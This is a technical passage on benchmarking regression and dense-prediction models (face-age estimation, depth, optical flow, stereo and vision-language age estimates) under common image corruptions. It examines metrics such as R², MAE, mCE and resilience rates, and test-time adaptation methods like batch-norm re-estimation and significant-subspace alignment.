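The relative version has two weaknesses that matter more in regression. A model that predicts 33 for every face has the same error with and without fog, so its relative corruption error is a perfect 0%. The score can also become meaningless when the corruption barely affects the baseline. If brightness raises the baseline's MAE from 5 to 5.1 years at every level, and another model's from 4 to 4.5, the second model's relative score is 500%, even though it is still more accurate. Either score can mislead without the MAE on clean images and under each corruption.

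### What the choice of baseline does

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline can be used, even one that gets every image wrong. With that baseline, each error rate is divided by 100%, so the mCE is the plain average error rate. Any baseline gives a valid score, but the choice of baseline can change how models rank.

In the invented example below, model A is better on noise and model B is better on blur. One baseline has an MAE of 32 years on noise and 8 on blur, much like the face-age model of Adachi and colleagues. The other has an MAE of 12 years on both.

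| Model | MAE, noise | MAE, blur | Plain average | mCE, baseline 32 and 8 | mCE, baseline 12 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 8 | 12 | 75% | 100% |
| B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 63% | 104% |

Model B is clearly better when scored against the baseline that fails on noise, but model A is slightly better against the even baseline. Because the error on noise is divided by 32, reducing it by one year lowers the noise score by only about 3 percentage points, while a one-year reduction on blur lowers the blur score by 12.5. Improvement on a corruption therefore counts for very little if the baseline does very badly on it.

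Classifier researchers avoid much of this confusion by all dividing their models' errors by the same AlexNet results. Age estimation has no standard baseline, so two papers' mCE values are comparable only if both papers use the same baseline on the same test images.

A constant guess is a simple alternative, since anyone can compute its error from the labels. R² already uses it. Rearranging the definition gives

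1 − R² = the model's mean squared error / the mean squared error of guessing ȳ

1 − R² is a kind of corruption error that uses squared errors instead of error rates, and the constant guess instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Unlike AlexNet, the constant guess has the same error under every corruption, so dividing by that error doesn't adjust for difficulty, and the hardest corruptions have the most influence on the average.

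### The face-age model's scores

Adachi and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on a random 80% of UTKFace. They then ran it, without adaptation, on faces with each of the 13 corruption types at level 5.

The table lists the results from the largest MAE to the smallest. The RMSE values are estimates that assume the true ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, as the noise and contrast scores imply.

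| Corruption | Family | R² | MAE, years | RMSE, years (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | digital | −3.906 | 39.99 | 44.3 |
| Impulse noise | noise | −2.539 | 32.02 | 37.6 |
| Gaussian noise | noise | −2.536 | 32.00 | 37.6 |
| Shot noise | noise | −2.522 | 31.92 | 37.5 |
| Snow | weather | −0.544 | 19.76 | 24.9 |
| Fog | weather | −0.029 | 15.52 | 20.3 |
| JPEG compression | digital | 0.069 | 13.91 | 19.3 |
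| Motion blur | blur | 0.159 | 12.64 | 18.3 |
| Defocus blur | blur | 0.410 | 10.12 | 15.4 |
| Pixelation | digital | 0.595 | 9.65 | 12.7 |
| Brightness | weather | 0.661 | 8.81 | 11.6 |
| Elastic transformation | digital | 0.711 | 7.92 | 10.8 |
| Zoom blur | blur | 0.658 | 7.68 | 11.7 |

Zoom blur has the lowest MAE, but elastic transformation has the highest R², so the mildest corruption depends on the metric. Zoom blur and brightness have almost the same R², although the MAE under zoom blur is more than a year lower. The estimated RMSE for zoom blur is about 1.5 times the MAE, compared with 1.3 for brightness. Most faces therefore had smaller errors under zoom blur than under brightness, while a minority had much larger ones, perhaps because those faces were off-centre and so more heavily smeared.

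In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, Paplhám and Franc (2023) also trained a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights to predict age as a number. Its MAE was 4.53 years on clean UTKFace faces that it had not seen. Their split and training settings differ from those of Adachi and colleagues, so the comparison is approximate. Relative to this clean-face error, zoom blur multiplies the error by about 1.7, Gaussian noise by 7 and the contrast corruption by nearly 9.

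Paplhám and Franc also trained models on other face collections and tested them on clean UTKFace faces. With the same network and starting weights, the MAE ranged from 5.93 to 12.83 years across collections. At the highest severity, six of the 13 corruptions, from zoom blur to motion blur, gave errors within that range. The other seven gave larger errors than any change of training collection did.

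### Noise and contrast: signs of a constant answer

If the model gives one constant answer under noise and another under the contrast corruption, R² fixes how far each must be from the average age. Since R² = −b²/variance, the two distances should have the ratio

√(3.906 / 2.536) = 1.24

If each constant is also above or below nearly every true age, the MAE is almost exactly b, so the two MAEs should have the same ratio. Their ratio is very nearly the same, at 39.99 / 32.00 = 1.25. The calculation also gives the standard deviation of the true ages, b/√(−R²), which is 20.1 years from the three noise types and 20.2 from contrast.

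If the model had instead ordered the faces perfectly but added a fixed number of years to each age, its errors would have no variance. R² would then be 1 − b²/variance, and the ratio of the distances would be √(4.906 / 3.536) = 1.18, which is clearly farther from 1.25. The predictions need not have been exactly equal, since a small amount of random variation around a constant answer would also fit. The plot in which the features of corrupted faces shrink almost to a point also supports the reading that the predictions were nearly constant.

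These numbers also give some evidence of the direction of the error. The average age in UTKFace is about 33, so a noise answer 32 years from it would be about 1 or 65. If it were 65, people older than that would raise the MAE above b. For example, if 8% of the faces were older than 65 by an average of 10 years, the MAE would be 1.6 years larger than b. The increase would be smaller for a contrast answer of about 73, because fewer people are that old, and the ratio of the MAEs would fall to around 1.2. The published ratio fits a noise answer near 1 slightly better. This suggests that the features vanish and leave only the small constant b of the last layer, rather than that the model mistakes noise for wrinkles.

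The possible answers are about 73 and −7. An age of −7 is impossible, but a model can still predict it if its last layer computes a weighted sum, which can be negative. All of this depends on small differences in published scores, and a histogram of the predicted ages would settle the question.

A second table from Adachi and colleagues, for images processed batch by batch, adds some support. The unadapted model doesn't change in that setting, so its scores should differ between the tables only if the corrupted images do. The six corruptions that alter an image the same way every time have identical scores in both tables. The score for motion blur, which has a random angle, changed from 0.159 to 0.187. The scores for fog, snow and elastic transformation, which are also partly random, changed by 0.011 or less.

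Noise is random too, yet the R² for all three noise types stayed the same to three decimal places. This could be because the model gives nearly the same answer whatever the noise, or because random differences averaged out over thousands of faces. The change for motion blur suggests that a difference of 0.03 between two papers may come only from different random angles.

### Why the fog score is harder to interpret

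The R² of −0.029 for fog is close to what a constant guess of the average age would score. It means that the mean squared error is about equal to the variance of the true ages, and many kinds of predictions can produce an error of that size. The score therefore doesn't show that the model guessed a constant, although Kang and colleagues found that predictions often drift toward the best constant.

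To see the options, let r be the correlation between predicted and true ages, k the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true ages, and S the standard deviation of the true ages. Expanding the variance of the errors gives

R² = 2rk − k² − (bias / S)²

With S = 20 years, each of the following would produce roughly the published score:

- The model gives every face the same age, about 3.4 years from the average (k = 0).
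- The predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the true ages and vary 80% as much, but are about 12 years too high or too low on average.
- The predictions have no bias and vary as much as the true ages, but their correlation with them is just under 0.5.

Subtracting or adding 12 years would raise R² to 0.32 in the second case, but no fixed correction could raise it above 0 in the first.

The MAE of 15.52 years doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. For a constant guess near the average age, the MAE is the typical distance of the ages from their average, which may well be about that large. Noise and contrast were easier to interpret because their constant predictions were so far from the average age that almost every error had the same sign. JPEG compression, with an R² of 0.069, is as ambiguous as fog. Reporting the bias and correlation along with R² removes most of this uncertainty and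 requires no further testing.

### Four corruptions govern the average

The mean R² over all 13 corruptions is −0.678. Because every corrupted copy has the same true ages, the model would also get this R² on all 13 copies pooled into one test set. By that measure, the model is much worse than guessing the average age for every face.

Most of the individual R² scores are far from the mean. The model beats the constant guess on 7 of the 13 corruptions, and the median R² is 0.069. Contrast and the three noise types account for about 71% of the total squared error and 56% of the total absolute error. Without those four, the mean R² is 0.299. The mean MAE is 18.61 years across all 13 corruptions and 11.78 without those four, and the median across all 13 is 13.91.

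The three noise types have almost identical scores, so the average probably counts one failure three times. Averaging within each family first doesn't help much, because the family means (−2.53 for noise, −0.63 for digital, 0.03 for weather and 0.41 for blur) average −0.68, about the same as before. The digital mean isn't representative of any of its four corruptions, since three have a positive R² and contrast has −3.906.

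The other published set of scores has the same pattern. The 13 values that Nguyen and colleagues list for their unadapted UTKFace model have a mean of −0.505 and a median of −0.023. The three lowest values pull the mean down, and the other ten average 0.199. The column headings may not match the numbers, but these figures are the same whichever corruption each value belongs to.

A reference model in the same table gives one reason to doubt the headings. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned it with the correct ages for each corruption, and it scored 0.959 under contrast but only 0.614 under brightness, and 0.899 under shot noise but 0.369 under impulse noise. In the corresponding test by Adachi and colleagues, scores were between 0.635 and 0.652 for the three noise types, and higher for brightness than for contrast. If some headings are in the wrong place, the two groups' models may agree more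 than they appear to in the published scores.

### Limits of the experiment

Adachi and colleagues tested only level 5, so their results don't show whether the model's MAE rises steadily from 5 to 32 years as noise gets stronger or stays near 6 until level 4 and then jumps. The benchmark's corruption error sums over all five levels, so a tester can't calculate it from these results. The tests also left out frost and frosted glass blur, which could move the average in either direction. Another failure as severe as the one under noise would lower the average noticeably.

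Two of the paper's tables give a conflicting R² of 0.020 for the unadapted model on UTKFace, and the caption of one describes the UTKFace scores as averages over corruption types. The version that Adachi and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025 still has this number. It is neither the mean of the 13 listed scores, which is −0.678, nor their median. It may come from an earlier run. A score of 0.020 would make the model look about as good as guessing the average age.

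It is also unclear which faces were in the test. Adachi and colleagues write that they trained on the original UTKFace images and added corruptions to the images for the target data, but they don't specify in the paper or their code's README whether they corrupted the held-out 20% or the whole collection.

The errors after adaptation suggest that the test included training faces. Adachi and colleagues' method for adjusting the model without labels reached an MAE of 3.27 years on pixelated faces. That is lower than the 4.53 years that Paplhám and Franc measured for the same type of network on clean, unseen faces, and lower than the 3.87 years of their best model, which used features learned from 50 million face images. When Paplhám and Franc trained a model on clean faces reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, slightly more detail than level 5 pixelation leaves in a 224-pixel image, the MAE was 5.83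 years.

An adaptation method that never sees the correct ages is unlikely to make a model more accurate on heavily pixelated new faces than other models are on sharp ones. A model could easily do this if it had already learned the ages of most of those faces. This is an inference, because other differences between the two groups' set-ups could explain part of the gap. A random split can also put different photographs of one person in both the training and test sets. Paplhám and Franc found this problem in most of the age-estimation papers they surveyed that used MORPH, another face dataset.

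If the test did include training faces, the MAEs for corruptions such as zoom blur and pixelation probably underestimate the error on new people, since the model could still recognise some of those faces. The noise and contrast scores would change little on new people, because under those corruptions the model predicts nearly the same age for everyone.

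## Scores by corruption for depth, pose and other tasks

The face-age scores come from one model at one severity level. Kong and colleagues published a far larger set for depth estimation in 2023. Their RoboDepth benchmark uses up to 18 corruptions to test 42 models that estimate the distance to every point in a photograph. Other groups have since run similar tests on newer depth models, on motion and stereo vision, and on age estimates by general-purpose AI models.

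### How RoboDepth measures depth error

KITTI-C, the outdoor half of RoboDepth, starts from 697 street photographs from KITTI, a dataset recorded from a moving car. Applying 18 corruptions at five severity levels gives 62,730 test images. NYUDepth2-C starts from 654 photographs of rooms and uses 15 corruptions at four levels, which gives 39,240 images. Kong and colleagues took 15 of their corruptions from the common-corruption benchmark and added darkness, colour quantization (too few distinct colours) and ISO noise (the grain of a camera set to high sensitivity). They tested 32 models on the outdoor images and 10 on the indoor images, all trained on clean images from the matching dataset.

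Their error score combines two standard measures. For a true distance d and a predicted distance d̂ at each pixel:

Abs Rel = average of |d̂ − d| / d

δ₁ = share of pixels where the larger of d̂/d and d/d̂ is below 1.25

depth estimation error (DEE) = (Abs Rel − δ₁ + 1) / 2

The DEE is the average of the mean relative error (Abs Rel) and the share of pixels whose error exceeds the threshold (1 − δ₁). MonoDepth2, the outdoor baseline, has an Abs Rel of 0.115 and a δ₁ of 0.877 on clean KITTI images, so its DEE is 0.119.

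Because the errors are relative, an error of 2 metres at a distance of 10 metres counts as much as an error of 10 metres at 50. The score also jumps at the threshold. A model that places everything 24% too far away has a DEE of 0.12, but at 26% its DEE is 0.63. A small difference in the predictions can therefore cause a large difference in DEE between two corruptions if many predictions lie near the threshold.

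### Why a poor model can look stable

RoboDepth reports a mean corruption error, with MonoDepth2 as the outdoor baseline and AdaBins, another depth model, as the indoor one. It also reports a resilience rate, which compares a model with itself. For one corruption with L severity levels:

resilience rate = Σ (1 − DEE at each level) / (L × (1 − DEE on clean images))

A rate of 100% means that the corruption has no effect on the score. The mean over all corruptions is the model's overall resilience.

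AdaBins has a mean corruption error of 100% by definition and a resilience of 85.8%. SimIPU without pre-training has a higher resilience, 92.5%, but a mean corruption error of 200%. Its resilience is high because it is already inaccurate on clean images, where its DEE is 0.372, and corruption raises that only to 0.419. The DEE of AdaBins rises from about 0.11 to 0.238, so AdaBins is more accurate on corrupted images than SimIPU is on clean ones.

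The same effect weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Kong and colleagues write that models cope better with blur and sensor faults if they haven't been pre-trained on ImageNet. For MonoDepth2, resilience to these corruptions is higher without pre-training (92.5% against 90.3%), but so is the average error (0.209 against 0.204). The resilience score is higher only because the model without pre-training does worse on clean images, with a DEE of 0.144 instead of 0.119.

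### Which corruptions hurt depth models most

The table gives the DEE of four models, averaged over severity levels. MonoDepth2 is a small convolutional network, and MonoViT uses a transformer. Both learned from video without measured distances, by predicting how one frame would look from another frame's camera position. BTS, a convolutional network, and DepthFormer, a transformer, learned from measured distances.

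| Corruption | MonoDepth2, outdoor | MonoViT, outdoor | BTS, indoor | DepthFormer, indoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.384 | 0.310 | 0.442 | 0.159 |
| Shot noise | 0.340 | 0.271 | 0.392 | 0.148 |
| Impulse noise | 0.389 | 0.293 | 0.512 | 0.156 |
| ISO noise | 0.388 | 0.290 | 0.474 | 0.157 |
| Defocus blur | 0.244 | 0.180 | 0.337 | 0.127 |
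| Frosted glass blur | 0.242 | 0.204 | 0.262 | 0.172 |
| Motion blur | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.231 | 0.119 |
| Zoom blur | 0.201 | 0.179 | 0.372 | 0.237 |
| Snow | 0.511 | 0.275 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.277 | 0.213 | – | – |
| Fog | 0.155 | 0.116 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.099 |
| Darkness | 0.280 | 0.243 | 0.269 | 0.150 |
| Contrast | 0.187 | 0.119 | 0.265 | 0.123 |
| JPEG compression | 0.196 | 0.154 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
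| Pixelation | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.101 |
| Elastic transformation | 0.129 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.112 |
| Colour quantization | 0.193 | 0.146 | 0.180 | 0.119 |

Noise is the most harmful family of corruptions for three of the four models. For MonoDepth2, the four noise types average 0.375 and the four blurs 0.226. Snow is worse still at 0.511. A model would get that score if, for example, its average error were 35% and only a third of the pixels fell within the threshold. The exception is DepthFormer, whose error rises only to about 0.155 under noise and is highest under zoom blur.

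The weather corruptions vary widely in difficulty. Brightness and fog are mild, adding 0.011 and 0.155 to MonoDepth2's error, while snow adds 0.392. However, the benchmark's fog does not vary with distance.

JPEG compression raises MonoDepth2's error from 0.119 to 0.196, more than fog or reduced contrast does, and is the seventh mildest of the 18 corruptions. Kong and colleagues describe depth models as robust to lossy compression, which is true in comparison with noise.

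Outdoors, elastic transformation raises MonoDepth2's DEE by only 0.010 in total, so false labels around displaced objects are unlikely to distort this part of the benchmark much. Indoors, it raises BTS's DEE by 0.060, so false labels could still distort the scores there.

### Architecture, resolution and model size

Accuracy on clean images does not reliably predict these scores. RA-Depth, a convolutional model, has a clean DEE of 0.096, much better than MonoDepth2's 0.119. On corrupted images, it averages 0.288, against 0.256 for MonoDepth2. Most of that loss comes from blur. Under defocus, RA-Depth's DEE is 0.499, compared with 0.244 for MonoDepth2.

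Transformers did best in both settings. Outdoors, MonoViT had a mean corruption error of 79%, or 75% in a high-resolution version. Indoors, DepthFormer reached 63%, but only in the version labelled as pre-trained on the larger, 22,000-class ImageNet. The version with the usual 1,000 classes scored 106%, slightly worse than the convolution-based AdaBins. Much of the apparent advantage of the architecture may therefore come from the pre-training data.

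Larger networks of the same kind were often less robust. Replacing MonoDepth2's 18-layer network with a 50-layer one left the clean error almost unchanged but raised the mean corruption error to 113%. The same change raised DynaDepth's mean corruption error from 110% to 120%. In the Lite-Mono series, which mixes convolution and transformer layers, the four sizes scored 93%, 100%, 93% and 91% from smallest to largest, so size made no clear difference.

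The effect of image resolution depends on the corruption. According to Kong and colleagues, models trained on larger images do about 30% better under noise. Their tables support this figure for the MonoDepth2 version trained on stereo pairs, whose error fell by 30% to 33% on the four noise types. The error of the version trained on video fell by only 7% to 15% on noise, and its mean corruption error got worse, at 106%, because defocus, darkness and snow did more damage. The scores for the video version may be wrong, because the same row appears again for a high-resolution model trained on both video and stereo pairs, and one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

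A gain under noise is plausible because the larger images have 2.7 times as many pixels, so each car or wall covers more of them. If the noise is equally strong per pixel at both sizes, a network can average it over more pixels in the larger images.

MonoDepth2 also did worse when it was trained on stereo pairs. Its mean corruption error was 100% when it learned from video, 118% with stereo pairs and 124% with both. Most of the increase came from noise and darkness. Kong and colleagues suggest that stereo training makes a model depend on details that match between the left and right images, which corruption destroys. MonoViT doesn't fit this explanation, because training on both lowered its error from 79% to 75%.

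The paper also finds that models trained without measured distances were less sensitive to lighting changes and motion blur than models trained with them. However, the models trained without measured distances were all tested outdoors and the others all indoors, so the difference could come from the scenes as easily as from the training.

### Depth foundation models on KITTI-C

The 2023 scores were soon out of date. In a competition based on RoboDepth that year, MonoDepth2 had an Abs Rel of 22.1% on the outdoor test. The winning entry had 12.1%, which is close to MonoDepth2's error on clean images.

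Researchers have since turned to depth foundation models, which learn from large mixtures of images and also work on datasets outside their training data. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything at Any Condition*, tested several on four of the 18 KITTI-C corruptions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenDepth*, added a model built from an image-editing network. The table shows Abs Rel in percent.

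| Model | Clean KITTI | Darkness | Snow | Motion blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaDepth | 8.5 | 16.3 | 33.8 | 23.4 | 27.4 |
| Depth Pro | 6.8 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| DepthAnything-AC | 8.3 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 15.3 |
| OpenDepth | 6.3 | 12.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 14.1 |

DynaDepth, an older model trained on KITTI itself, is about as accurate as Depth Anything V2 on clean images. Snow multiplies DynaDepth's error by 4, but Depth Anything V2's by only 1.4. For the last three models in the table, Gaussian noise is the hardest of the four corruptions, and snow is the mildest or nearly the mildest. Not all foundation models share this pattern, since Depth Pro still does worst in snow.

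OpenDepth has the lowest error in every column except snow. Its lead comes from its accuracy on clean images, since all four corruptions add more to its error than to that of Depth Anything V2. Gaussian noise, for example, adds 7.8 percentage points to OpenDepth's error and 7.4 to Depth Anything V2's.

Sun and colleagues made DepthAnything-AC by training Depth Anything V2 further on darkened, blurred and otherwise altered images. It improves on the original by at most 0.4 points here. Sun and colleagues call the gains on such benchmarks limited and attribute this partly to sparse, noisy distance measurements. They saw larger gains on DA-2K, a dataset where a model only has to tell which of two points is closer. With added blur, Depth Anything V2 was right for 86.2% of the pairs and DepthAnything-AC for 88.0%, compared with about 95% for both on clean images. Because DepthAnything-AC and OpenDepth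 were both trained on corruptions similar to those in the test, their results don't show how either model would handle an unfamiliar one.

These scores can't be compared with RoboDepth's because the evaluation first scales and shifts each prediction, in inverse depth, to fit the true distances as closely as possible. If noise made a whole street look twice as far away, this step would remove the error. The scores therefore measure whether a model still recovers the layout of a scene, not its absolute distances. The alignment is probably why DynaDepth's error on clean images is 8.5% here and about 11% in RoboDepth.

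### Motion and stereo

Some models estimate numbers from two or more images. Optical flow models estimate the movement of each pixel between two video frames. Stereo models estimate disparity, the sideways offset of each point between the left and right camera images, which is used to calculate distance. Scene flow combines the two to describe motion in three dimensions.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) adapts 20 corruptions to stereo video from Spring, a computer-rendered dataset. Corrupting each frame separately would be unrealistic for these tasks, since frost on a lens keeps its pattern from one frame to the next. In *RobustSpring*, frost therefore stays coherent over time but differs between the cameras. Brightness changes equally in both. Snow and rain are particles that move through the three-dimensional scene, and fog thickens with distance, following the optical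 law. Noise changes in every frame, as it does in a real sensor.

Oei and colleagues use one strength per corruption instead of five. They set it with SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look, where 1 means identical. They aimed for an SSIM of about 0.7 for most corruptions and 0.2 for noise, because SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur.

Their robustness score R doesn't use the correct answer at all. It measures how far the prediction moves when the image is corrupted:

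R = average over pixels of ‖f(I) − f(I′)‖

I is the clean image and I′ is the corrupted one. For optical flow, R is in pixels. The stated reason for defining the score this way is that accuracy and robustness are separate qualities. A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. R therefore has the same weakness as the resilience rate and should be reported with the error on clean images.

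With the clean error E, the triangle inequality limits what the error E′ on corrupted images can be:

|R − E| ≤ E′ ≤ R + E

SEA-RAFT, for example, has a clean error of 0.36 pixels, and its predictions move by 2.96 pixels on average under corruption, so its average error under corruption must be between about 2.6 and 3.3 pixels. SPyNet, an older model, has a clean error of 4.16 and an average movement of 4.29, so its error could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 8.5. Movement is therefore a close estimate of error under corruption only when the model is accurate on clean images.

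The table shows the movement for four of the nine flow models, in pixels, averaged within each of the dataset's five families.

| Model | Colour | Blur | Noise | Quality | Weather | Mean | Median | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 2.96 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| GMFlow | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 0.94 |
| RAFT | 1.1 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 5.64 | 2.60 | 1.48 |
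| FlowNet2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 24.3 | 7.01 | 1.47 | 1.04 |

Weather corruptions contribute most to the mean scores. Rain moves FlowNet2's predictions by 64 pixels and snow by 40, and together they make up 74% of its total. FlowNet2 ranks eighth of the nine models by mean but third by median. SEA-RAFT and GMFlow have almost the same mean, but SEA-RAFT's comes from large shifts in a few places and GMFlow's from small shifts almost everywhere. Corruption moves 41% of GMFlow's predictions by more than a pixel, compared with 18% of SEA-RAFT's.

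The high scores for rain and snow don't all represent mistakes, because a falling snowflake moves, and a model that tracks it gives a different answer from the one it gave for the clean scene. Oei and colleagues found that the more accurate models keep these changes close to the particles, while others spread them over the background. They add that a driver-assistance system should ignore snow, but a film editor may want it treated as part of the scene.

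JPEG compression moves the predictions of SEA-RAFT, the best flow model, by 4.0 pixels, more than any kind of noise does. One possible reason is that the block edges stay on a fixed grid while the scene moves, so they look like stationary objects. Defocus blur moves the predictions by only 0.2 pixels. Both frames are equally blurred, so the model can still match shapes between them.

In stereo matching, Gaussian noise shifts LEAStereo's predicted disparities by 81 pixels on average, while defocus blur shifts them by 2. The same noise shifts RAFT-Stereo's disparities by 20 pixels, but rain shifts them by 79, compared with 22 for LEAStereo. Training data can matter as much as design. When LEAStereo used weights trained on KITTI, the standard deviation of its shifts across corruptions was 5 pixels instead of 31, so noise can't have shifted its disparities by anywhere near 80. This version was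 less accurate on clean images than the other LEAStereo version.

The corruptions changed the flow estimates of the two scene-flow models by 3.4 pixels for M-FUSE and 5.0 pixels for RAFT-3D. Neither was more stable than the better models that estimate only flow.

### Age estimates by vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Such models can estimate age without special training, and Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, tested six of them under the common corruptions, alongside two networks trained for the task. Like the score for flow models, theirs measures how far the estimate moves:

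deviation = average of |f(x) − f(c(x))| / (largest movement that corruption c causes in any image)

This measure needs no true ages, which is useful because CelebA, one of the four photo collections in the test, has none. But dividing the average change by the largest change makes it hard to see which corruptions are worst. If noise moves estimates by 5 years on average and 50 at most, and brightness moves them by 1 year on average and 10 at most, both get a deviation of 0.1.

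The two specialised networks were about equally stable on all four collections, but most of the vision-language models were much more stable on CelebA photographs of celebrities they could name than on other faces. Imgrund and colleagues attribute this to an "identity shortcut", in which the model recognises the person and recalls an age instead of estimating it from the face. For example, Gemma 3 gives an age of 50 for a photograph of the actor Will Smith at 32, with or without heavy noise. For a person it doesn't recognise, noise changes its answer from 25 to 60.

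They estimated the effect on clean images by comparing each model with MiVOLO, a specialised network that is unlikely to have learned celebrities' identities. Gemini 3 Flash differed from MiVOLO by 3.0 years on randomly chosen faces and by 4.5 years on celebrities it recognised, an increase of about 1.5 years. The increase was 1.2 years for Gemma 3 and 0.4 years or less for the other four models. Qwen 3.5 showed no increase, perhaps because it takes the shortcut for nearly all CelebA faces, even when it gets the name wrong.

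Stable predictions on famous faces are therefore weak evidence that a model can estimate age from a noisy photograph, and they don't imply accuracy. On AgeDB, a collection of celebrity photographs with known ages, the five models with published errors were off by 6.5 to 13.5 years on clean images. The average changes in prediction cover adversarial perturbations as well as common corruptions, so they can't be compared directly with scores from the standard benchmark.

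### The same corruptions across tasks

The table ranks corruptions separately within each test because age error (in years), DEE and flow movement (in pixels) have no common unit. It covers the 13 corruption types in the face-age test of Adachi and colleagues, and a rank of 1 marks the most harmful. The depth ranks use DEE on KITTI-C, and the flow ranks use movement.

| Corruption | Face age | Depth, MonoDepth2 | Depth, MonoViT | Flow, SEA-RAFT | Flow, RAFT |
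|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Impulse noise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gaussian noise | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Shot noise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 (tie) | 3 |
| Snow | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fog | 6 | 10 | 12 | 6 (tie) | 8 |
| JPEG compression | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Motion blur | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Defocus blur | 9 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| Pixelation | 10 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 9 |
| Brightness | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
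| Elastic transformation | 12 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Zoom blur | 13 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Snow and the three noise types are in the upper half of every column, and brightness and elastic transformation are always near the bottom. This agreement is surprising because the tasks are so different. However, the pattern does not hold for every model, since DepthFormer has low errors under noise.

Zoom blur is the corruption whose severity depends most clearly on the task. It is the mildest for portraits, where the face is near the sharp centre of the image, but ranks much higher in severity for streets and rooms, which have important content out to the edges. It was the worst of all 15 types in the COCO pose test of Wang, Jin and colleagues, although displaced labels may have added to the loss.

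JPEG compression ranks similarly for age and depth: seventh for age, and eighth and ninth for depth. Its reported effects differ more. It roughly triples the face-age model's error, to 13.9 years, while Kong and colleagues call depth models robust to it. Most of this apparent disagreement could arise because the face-age figure is for level 5 alone, while the depth figures are averages over five levels, four of them milder.

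Severity may also partly explain why contrast ranks first for age but lower for depth, since the depth averages include much milder levels of it. Training also has a large effect. Without ImageNet pre-training, MonoDepth2's error under contrast more than doubles, from 0.187 to 0.416, and contrast moves from ninth place to third. Another face-age model, tested by Nguyen and colleagues, apparently handled contrast well. The first-place ranking therefore probably reflects one model at one severity level rather than age estimation in general.

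Differences in image resolution make it hard to compare blur scores for depth and flow. KITTI-C images are only 192 pixels high, and the standard defocus disc has a fixed size in pixels, so it covers far more of a distant car than it would in a high-resolution frame. RobustSpring instead uses SSIM to set the strength of its blur. Defocus ranks fifth for depth and near the bottom for flow, but this difference could reflect the task, the image size or both.

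## How much of the error adaptation and retraining remove

How much error a repair removes can show where the error came from. If an adjustment that uses no correct answers removes most of a model's error, the corrupted images must still contain the information the model needs, and the error came from shifted features. If much of the error remains even after training with correct answers on images with the same corruption, the corruption may have destroyed that information. Adachi and colleagues tried both kinds of repair on their face-age model, with the same 13 corruptions at level 5.

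### Re-estimating the normalization statistics

The simplest repair changes only the means and standard deviations in the batch-normalization layers, which normally come from clean training images. The tester runs batches of corrupted images, which need no labels, through the network in training mode without updating any weights. Each batch-normalization layer computes the mean and standard deviation of its filter responses on these images and uses them in place of the stored values.

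In the early layers, this undoes the contrast corruption almost exactly, as it would in the invented two-layer network. Noise is harder to undo. It increases the standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the noise and the trace of a wrinkle by the same factor. The values return to their usual range, but the wrinkle is still just as hard to distinguish from the noise.

Replacing the statistics cut the face-age model's mean absolute error (MAE) from 39.99 to 7.59 years under contrast corruption and from 32.00 to 10.37 years under Gaussian noise. Nothing else in the network changed, so the old statistics probably caused most of the error in both cases.

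New statistics don't help with every kind of shift. Adachi and colleagues also trained a model to read house numbers and tested it on handwritten digits. There, new statistics lowered its R² from 0.406 to 0.396. Handwriting differs from house numbers in shape as well as in contrast and colour, and rescaling the filter responses can't correct the difference in shape.

### Significant-subspace alignment

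Adachi and colleagues propose a stronger method, significant-subspace alignment (SSA), which adjusts the network until the features of corrupted images have the same means and variances as those of clean ones. SSA compares the two sets of features only along the directions in which clean features vary most.

1. After training, run the training images through the model and compute the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix of the features.
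2. Find the K directions v₁, …, v_K along which the features vary most (their principal components), and the variance λₖ along each. The default K is 100. Store μ, the directions and the variances. The method doesn't need the training images again.
3. Give each direction the weight αₖ = 1 + |w · vₖ|, where w holds the weights of the last layer. A direction that strongly affects the predicted age gets a large weight, and one that doesn't affect it gets a weight of 1.
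4. Run a batch of unlabelled test images through the model. For each image, compute its position vₖ · (z − μ) along each direction, and then the mean mₖ and variance qₖ of these positions over the batch.
5. Compute the loss L = ½ Σ αₖ [ (mₖ² + λₖ)/qₖ + (mₖ² + qₖ)/λₖ − 2 ].
6. Change the network slightly to lower L, then continue with the next batch. Only the scale γ and shift β of the normalization layers change.

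Half the bracket is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions, one for clean features and one for corrupted features. It is zero when mₖ = 0 and qₖ = λₖ.

Suppose a direction has weight 1. If corrupted faces have the same variance along it as clean faces but a mean two standard deviations away, the direction adds 4 to the loss. If they have the same mean but only 1% of the variance, it adds 49. The loss therefore strongly penalizes features for losing nearly all their variance, as this model's features did under corruption.

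### Why aligning every feature can fail

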